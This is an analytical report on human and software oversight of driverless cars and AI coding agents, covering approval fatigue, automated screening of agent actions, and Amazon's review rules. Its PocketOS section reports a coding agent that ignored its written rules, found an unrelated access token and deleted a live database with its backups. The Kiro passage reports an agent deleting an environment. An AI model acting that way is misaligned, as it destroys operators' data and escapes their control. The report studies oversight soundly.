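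A lower supervision ratio would not necessarily have prevented this, because the agent did respond. A second agent might have caught the error, but checking every answer would double the work and make surges worse. A less burdensome rule would require two answers only when a wrong "no" could endanger a child, and would keep the car stopped until both arrived.

The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their cars will reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject an agent's answer when it requested help because its software was uncertain. The safeguard is therefore likely to be weakest in the situations that depend most on the agent's judgement.

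### The Markey investigation

Markey had written to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, asking 14 questions about their remote assistance. His office published its conclusions in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies' letters and later correspondence provide this comparison:

| Company | Where assistants work | Remote driving | Usual one-way signal delay (milliseconds) |
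|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | Not given (333 at worst) |

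Every company in the investigation refused to disclose how often its assistants intervene. The investigation found that only Waymo used assistants abroad, and only Waymo had a substantial share of assistants without an American driving licence. Signal delays varied widely, and no federal standard defines a safe delay. The school bus case also cast doubt on the claim that cars would ignore dangerous advice.

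Markey's office also asked whether the agent in the school bus case held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The Board had already reported that the agent was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against employing agents abroad. The Board has not reported a problem with the connection. The emphasis on signal delay seems misplaced in general, because the research the office cites on the dangers of a 300-millisecond delay concerns remote driving, not remote assistance, and cars in San Francisco waited minutes for a free agent.

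The most important finding for staffing is that companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was "not material" to how well its cars perform, since the cars often send requests that they then resolve on their own. May Mobility said that companies measure remote assistance sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy. Motional revealed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. It did not give the total number of interactions, so the share could have fallen partly because other kinds of request increased.

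The companies are right that a count of requests would be a poor measure of a car's ability. A car programmed to be cautious may send many requests and be safer than one that sends few. But regulators could collect more useful figures, such as how many requests per mile need a human answer, how long cars wait at the busiest times and how often the answers are wrong. Without these figures, nobody outside a company can tell whether its remote assistance team is large enough.

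Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### New rules and later incidents

California acted first, on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted training and licensing standards for remote assistants. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where it drives. The department told the State Assembly that a foreign driving licence is valid for remote assistants, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines.

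Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The rule sets a response time but lets each company decide its own staffing, much as Part 53 lets reactor owners propose their own crews. Neither the department's announcement nor the Assembly's summary mentions a minimum ratio of assistants to cars or a time limit for answering calls from the cars.

The rules also require companies to report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout would not have met this condition, because the cars eventually drove on. The new reports could therefore leave out most of the effects of another surge, although the Public Utilities Commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more.

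More recently, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones, and California barred them from freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

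The recall notice for the 3,871 cars had already warned that they might fail to recognise a construction zone and enter it at speed. Remote assistance offers little protection against this failure, however many agents are on duty. The agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars, and a car that has not detected a construction zone will not request help with it.

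## People approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Like a driverless taxi, it sometimes stops and waits for a person. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a fault in a login page. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This repeats until the model finishes the task or asks a question, or the developer interrupts.

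A coding agent that needs permission asks for it after choosing an action and before carrying it out. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file edit and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer sees the command and allows or refuses it. Developers who find this tedious can write rules that allow certain commands, or switch to full auto-approval, where the agent never asks.

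The supervisor is usually the developer who set the task. A developer watching one agent has far fewer systems to supervise than a Waymo supervisor does, but may have to approve or reject dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Approving actions is also a separate job from reviewing code. A command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program, so a senior engineer who reviews the code later would not see it.

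### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to examine how supervision changes as people get used to the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

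Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

A less comforting interpretation is that experienced users check less. The rise in interruptions does not rule this out, because people who have turned off permission requests can no longer refuse them, and interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. Anthropic's explanation implies that refusals do not count as interruptions. If each turn produces three requests and a developer refuses 7% of them, the average rate Anthropic has reported elsewhere, about 20% of turns would include a refusal. A developer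 who then switched to auto-approval and interrupted 9% of turns would be correcting the agent less than half as often as before.

Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 human interruptions by cause. The largest group, 32%, involved people supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). Only some of these interruptions could have caught a real error, and the study does not show how many did or how many errors passed without an interruption.

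Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Experienced and newer users may also be different kinds of people. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start. Experience here means experience with Claude Code, so a user with 750 sessions could be a junior programmer.

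*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives more support to the idea that people check less. In line with Anthropic's account, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else.

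Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it by using more safeguards or by looking harder at the requests they still received. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, more freedom went with more frequent approval of this kind. None of the 110 comparisons between freedom and the use of safeguards showed a significant link.

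Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

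These answers are self-reported, and people may be poor judges of their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that participants could describe lapses in their oversight of AI but might not notice them at the time. Even with a detailed log of an agent's steps, participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors with large effects.

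Developers who intervene are mostly trying to keep the work on course. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may therefore be good at steering an agent and still miss a dangerous action. Anthropic's usage figures show that they still pay some attention, but not that they supervise as well as before.

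### What a 93% approval rate means

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to an often-cited figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which presents it as a sign of approval fatigue. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. OpenAI uses a second AI agent to review some of the actions of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved about 99% of the actions it reviewed within the company. The reviewer does not get bored, but it refused a smaller share of requests than Claude Code's users did. The requests were not the same, but the comparison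 shows that a perfectly attentive reviewer could also approve almost every request.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read them. This does not mean that 39% of plans are dangerous, because people can reject a plan when they would prefer another approach. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers begin their oversight while configuring the agent and planning the work. Many people also avoid requests to approve individual actions when they can. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

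### How more requests can make a reviewer less useful

Each extra approval request takes a few seconds and can also make the reviewer worse at judging the others. This approval fatigue resembles the alarm fatigue that researchers suspect in nurses.

In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. Under one policy, it asks a person to approve only the 20 that look riskiest, which include eight of the dangerous ones. Under the other, it asks for approval of all 200.

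| Policy | Requests | Dangerous actions shown | Share the reviewer catches | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the riskiest actions | 20 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Ask about every action | 200 | 10 | 40% | 4 |

The first policy lets two dangerous actions through unreviewed but still stops more than the second. To match that under the second policy, the reviewer would have to catch at least 72% of dangerous actions while reading ten times as many requests. The shorter list works only if it includes enough of the dangerous actions. If it included four of them instead of eight, the reviewer would stop 3.6, and asking about everything would be slightly better.

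*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reached the same general result with a computer model. The model combined a set of 125 actions with a simulated reviewer who is completely reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and then gets worse with each additional one. Sending this reviewer more actions helped at first, but past a certain point more danger got through. The study used no human subjects, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. It therefore shows what fatigue would imply for the design of an agent, but not how quickly real people tire or whether the effect is large.

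Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions as each one. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. If real colleagues differed that much, adding a second reviewer would catch some more dangerous actions but also lead to many arguments.

### Experiments with real reviewers

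Anthropic has since tested real people. For the August article, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, but the researchers recorded the answer.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's screening software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

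This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Reviewers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If the reviewer in the invented example caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, asking about 20 actions would stop about 1.4 of the ten dangerous ones, and asking about all 200 would stop 0.8. Asking about 20 is still better, but neither policy offers much protection.

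The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Developers may read requests more carefully when their own files are at stake, so 13.6% could be too pessimistic. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the drop during a session. However, Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, so testers who had clicked through 50 requests by then might have been the hasty ones. Anthropic also ran the comparison while preparing to make the software its default.

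Adding human review to the software would have helped very little. The testers refused only six commands that the software allowed, so if every tester had reviewed what it let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even that gain assumes people would have checked just as carefully with the software in place, and research on automation complacency suggests they would have been less careful.

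Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Where people approved the agent's actions manually, 6.3% of sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where software screened the actions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

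A smaller experiment found no benefit from sending people fewer approval requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, software cleared eight harmless actions and the person decided the other ten, including all seven that went too far.

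The first group blocked 59.6% of the seven actions and the second 53.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who received fewer requests, most of which they should have refused, were no more suspicious. But 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to set in, and some of the seven actions were things a user might welcome. For example, more than 80% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, so people who approved an action were not always being inattentive.

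Letting people set the rules does not help much if they use them to request more prompts. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Of the actions that went ahead, the person had approved nine in ten when asked.

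The timing of requests can matter as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirmations at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred them. People had been dissatisfied with confirming only at the end. The result is about efficiency and does not show that well-timed requests catch more dangerous actions.

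*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends training reviewers to recognise fatigue and rotating them to protect their attention. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one might have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 5% to 17%. Rotation would require more staff, and most dangerous commands would still get through. Rest also would not restore skills that had faded through disuse.

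### Letting software screen most actions

Coding tools now let software make most approval decisions. In Codex, most actions run inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage, and a reviewing agent judges requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three reached a person. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Anthropic made its version the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026.

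At 30 seconds each, 720 requests would take a person six hours, and three would take a minute and a half. On that basis, one developer could supervise many more agents. But, like Bainbridge's operators, the person who receives the three remaining requests has not followed the work that led to them and is likely to get the difficult ones.

The software also misses some dangerous actions. An early version of Anthropic's screening let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of these misses, the screening detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic called the 17% rate an improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approved each action. OpenAI's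 reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases of the same general kind. Both companies ran their own tests, and the results depend on which cases they chose.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that screening by software is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If the screening software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This catches an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but not a single harmful action that the software allows.

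### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. To fix this, the agent set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume with one command in nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

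The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval. At about that time, users could set Cursor to ask about every command, run commands in a sandbox or run everything without asking, according to a thread on its user forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*. The public accounts therefore do not show whether a person approved the deletion, so the case is not evidence of approval fatigue.

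A request for approval might not have prevented the deletion. It would have shown a command containing "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers. The word "delete" should have made a careful developer pause. But the command did not show that the volume held live data, that the token worked outside the staging environment, or that deleting the volume would also delete the backups. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. A developer with the same knowledge could have read the whole command and still approved it as a harmless change to a test system.

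PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Crane published a text in which the agent, asked afterwards to explain its actions, listed the rules it had broken. This confirms that the model had received the rules, but a language model's account of its own behaviour may not reflect what caused it. For supervision, it matters more that the rules were only text and that Railway's systems did not enforce them.

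Railway's own account identifies largely the same weak points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

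Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) then announced that the company had extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. This does more to correct failures than another approval request would. Even an experienced person watching the agent could not realistically have understood the command and interrupted it within nine seconds. But Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with a two-day delay the same person could have reversed it without being more senior or attentive. Extra time makes up for a small crew here much as it does in a reactor that stays safe for hours without help.

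In Anthropic's February study, about 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is roughly 80 in every 10,000, compared with the 720 that would have needed a person's approval in OpenAI's example. A reviewer who saw only those 80 would have far fewer requests to read, if the software could identify them. That can be difficult. At PocketOS, the irreversible action looked like routine maintenance on a test system.

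## Senior sign-off on AI-assisted code at Amazon

Before a coding agent's work reaches customers, the developer usually submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague approves it or asks for revisions. In March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon's retail business would need a more senior engineer to approve any change they had made with AI. Amazon said there was no such rule.

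### The incidents

The earliest incident in the dispute was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, where a tool that shows customers their spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". An AWS spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters. In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", meaning wrongly configured access controls, and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

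Amazon may already have had a form of sign-off. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a second-hand summary of press coverage, says that two people normally need to approve Kiro's changes. In December, Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

On 2 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's retail site saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, the website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay or see prices. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, put the lost orders at 120,000 for the first outage and 6.3 million for the second. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the first outage, and the second resulted from a change that someone deployed without going through the formal approval process. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back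 in the loop*, counts four severe incidents on the retail site in a single week.

### The briefing note and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times based its report on an email and a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March, which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, had asked staff to attend. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. It also contained the sentence about senior approval, which became the headline when Ars Technica republished the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

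Amazon published its reply the next day. It called the meeting routine and said that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first assertions. The two sides disagree on these points:

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December AWS outage? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted the environment | Wrongly set access controls, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
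| Was there a second AWS incident involving AI? | Yes | No second event affected AWS |
| Did AI contribute to the retail outages? | The note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a trend | Only one recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Must seniors approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, if the author is junior or mid-level | No, and there are no new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools |
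| Did job cuts lead to more incidents? | Several engineers said so | Amazon disputes this |

Some of these statements can be true together. In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer wrote the change by hand, it contained no AI-written code, but "AI-assisted" would still be a fair description. Amazon was counting outages from about a week, whereas the note's trend reportedly went back to the third quarter of 2025. The Decoder quotes an earlier Amazon statement that the second AWS incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". This is compatible with the later denial if the fault was in an internal system.

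Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, but the company did tighten its approvals. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems. According to NDTV, engineers had to document every code change, have two people review it and pass automated checks. These requirements are consistent with Amazon's denial because they applied whether or not the author used AI, and NDTV does not mention any requirement that the reviewers be senior.

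The public accounts do not show whether the sentence in the note described a rule in force, a proposal that managers later dropped, or the practice of a few teams. They also do not show how many of the incidents since the previous autumn involved AI, or whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but outsiders have no failure rates to compare.

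### Whether a senior reviewer would have helped

A senior reviewer had the best chance of helping in the incident involving bad wiki advice, because someone who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date. The outage of 5 March is different, because an approver's seniority doesn't matter if an engineer can deploy a change without going through the approval process. The same applies to the December incident if Kiro's permissions let it act without the usual two approvals. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, another second-hand summary, says that some of the retail failures occurred where two-person authorisation was missing or bypassed. Amazon therefore needed to make its systems enforce approvals before it could gain much from changing who gave them.

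A sign-off rule also needs people to carry it out. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers according to Roytburg, and another 16,000 the following January. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) points out that mandatory peer review depends on the kind of staff Amazon had been laying off. Quinn is a persistent critic of AWS and does not show that the cuts reduced the number of reviewers, but simple arithmetic can help assess review capacity.

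### How many seniors the rule would occupy

If ten engineers each produce six AI-assisted changes a day and a careful review takes 30 minutes, their 60 changes need 30 hours of review a day. Four seniors who did nothing else for eight hours could just about manage this, but they would be busy 94% of the time, and changes would often have to wait.

Six changes a day is more than most engineers produce, at least on the best evidence so far. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44 changes a month, or about two per working day. The number of seniors needed for ten engineers depends on both the rate of changes and how much of the day seniors can give to review:

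| Hours of review per senior per day | Seniors needed at six changes per engineer | Seniors needed at two changes per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the whole day) | 4 | 2 |
| 5.6 (70% of the day) | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |

Few companies would keep senior engineers only to read other people's code, so the lower rows are the realistic ones. At six changes a day and two hours of review, the team would need more seniors than juniors.

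Restricting the rule to AI-assisted changes would save very little time. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of changes by the end of the period, so the rule would have covered nearly everything. A manager could save more time by sending seniors only the riskiest fifth of changes, though someone or something would have to identify those correctly. In the example, this leaves 12 changes and six hours of review, which two seniors could handle in less than half a day each.

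The other way to cope is to review less carefully. At five minutes per change, a single senior could approve all 60 in five hours. Every change would have a senior's approval, so the company's records would look the same as if the reviews had been thorough.

### Review load at one company

He and colleagues found signs of both responses. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

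The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing:

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The total number of changes tripled, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have approved changes silently because the code was good and needed no comment, but the changes were also getting larger, which makes that explanation less likely.

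The available measures of quality did not get worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are the best evidence against the idea that lighter human review soon leads to disaster. But the study had no data on outages, and the revert rate would hardly move if one change in 50,000 took down a retail site for six hours. He and colleagues also warn that the company may have chosen safer work for AI.

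After adjustment for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. This fits *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey in which 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by time spent. Running the code ranked about one place higher when AI had written the change. The ranking doesn't show whether reviews take longer overall, but running code is generally slower than reading it, so 30 minutes may be too little for some changes.

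Targets can make hasty approval worse, because a senior engineer whose performance rating depends on the number of reviews has a reason to finish each one quickly. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers published in October 2026, Terkowitz (2026) acknowledged that Amazon had sometimes measured staff by numbers of code changes and reviews. The memo calls such measures "deeply flawed" but adds that they correlate well with results.

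### What seniority adds to a review

Little direct evidence exists on whether senior engineers catch more faults in AI-written code. He et al. cite research in which the ability to check and debug AI output was concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap between them and beginners. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies linked the quality of human reviews to the reviewer's experience. But the paper measures experience as familiarity with the project rather than rank, and a senior engineer from another team may know less about a piece of code than the junior who works on it every day.

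An author's rank also affects how reviewers rate code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece was randomly labelled as the work of a beginner or a principal engineer, and as written with or without AI. Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a beginner had written it, and senior and junior reviewers showed the same bias. The AI label made no measurable difference.

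The effect was small, at around 0.15 standard deviations, and reviewers left as many comments on supposedly junior work as on senior work. It may be smaller still in ordinary teams, where reviewers know the author, or where the gap in rank is narrower. Still, it exposes a weakness in the reported Amazon rule, which requires extra approval only for juniors even though reviewers already judge seniors' code more kindly. If a senior accepts the same faulty suggestion from an AI tool as a junior, reviewers are less likely to question it.

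There is still a reasonable case for the distinction. Butler and colleagues cite a study of more than two million code reviews at Google in which senior authors had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback. They estimate that bias against juniors could account for roughly a third of that difference. The estimate is rough because it combines an experiment with records from another company, but real differences in the work could explain some of the rest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also found that 26% of surveyed reviewers considered low-effort, AI-generated changes from newcomers a major problem. A senior's approval may be most useful for a newcomer who cannot yet tell whether the AI's answer is right.

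### Letting software approve changes

Since September 2026, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, has been able to approve code changes, so the approver no longer has to be a person. Copilot's approval counts towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). GitHub hosts code for much of the software industry, so the option is widely available, although it is still a preview and off by default. Administrators can limit Copilot to certain files. Its approval lapses if the author adds anything afterwards, as a person's would.

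A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. A project that requires only one approval could therefore accept AI-written code that no person has approved. An AI reviewer does not tire, but it may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code if the two are built on similar models. People can also miss the same problem, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, but colleagues at least have worked on different things.

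Tom Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests letting Copilot approve documentation and tests while people approve anything that touches logins or payments. In the worked example, if Copilot could safely approve four-fifths of the 60 changes, the seniors' work would fall from 30 hours to six. But file type is an imperfect guide to risk, because a one-line change to an obscure settings file can stop a whole service. The saving also depends on how often Copilot wrongly approves a dangerous change, and GitHub's announcement gives no error rate.

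Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, doubts that repeated human approval works, The Next Web reported in June 2026. He compared it to the way nurses become less responsive to alarms, and experiments with coding agents have since measured this approval fatigue. Brandwine prefers strict limits on what each agent can do, with the person who deployed it remaining accountable for the result. Accountability gives that person a reason to set the agent up carefully, but the limits have to stop bad changes because accountability can't do so by itself.

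### Where future seniors come from

Requiring senior approval depends on having senior engineers, most of whom learned by doing junior work. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and software companies could similarly rely on engineers who learned to program before AI wrote most of the code.

Reviews are part of that training, because juniors learn from seniors' comments what was wrong and why. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved. Senior sign-off could help reverse this if seniors had time to explain their decisions, since a junior learns from an approval without comments only that the change was acceptable.

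A shortage of senior engineers could take years to appear. Suppose a company has 20 seniors and loses 10% of them each year. It hires four juniors a year, half of whom stay and become seniors after six years, which exactly replaces the two who leave. If the company stops hiring juniors for three years, it still has 20 seniors six years after the pause begins. It then has no one to promote for three years, and the number falls to about 15. It could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but not if its competitors had made the same cut.

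Evidence suggests that employers have begun hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from America's largest payroll company to compare workers by age and occupation. In the August 2025 version, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. This estimate controls for shocks that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

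Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied CVs and job adverts covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals, so it would be easy to miss from inside a company.

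Both findings are open to dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and firms that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first. Controlling for each firm's overall performance does not remove this effect if the firm spares its senior staff from the cuts. Companies that advertise for AI specialists may also have been reorganising for other reasons.

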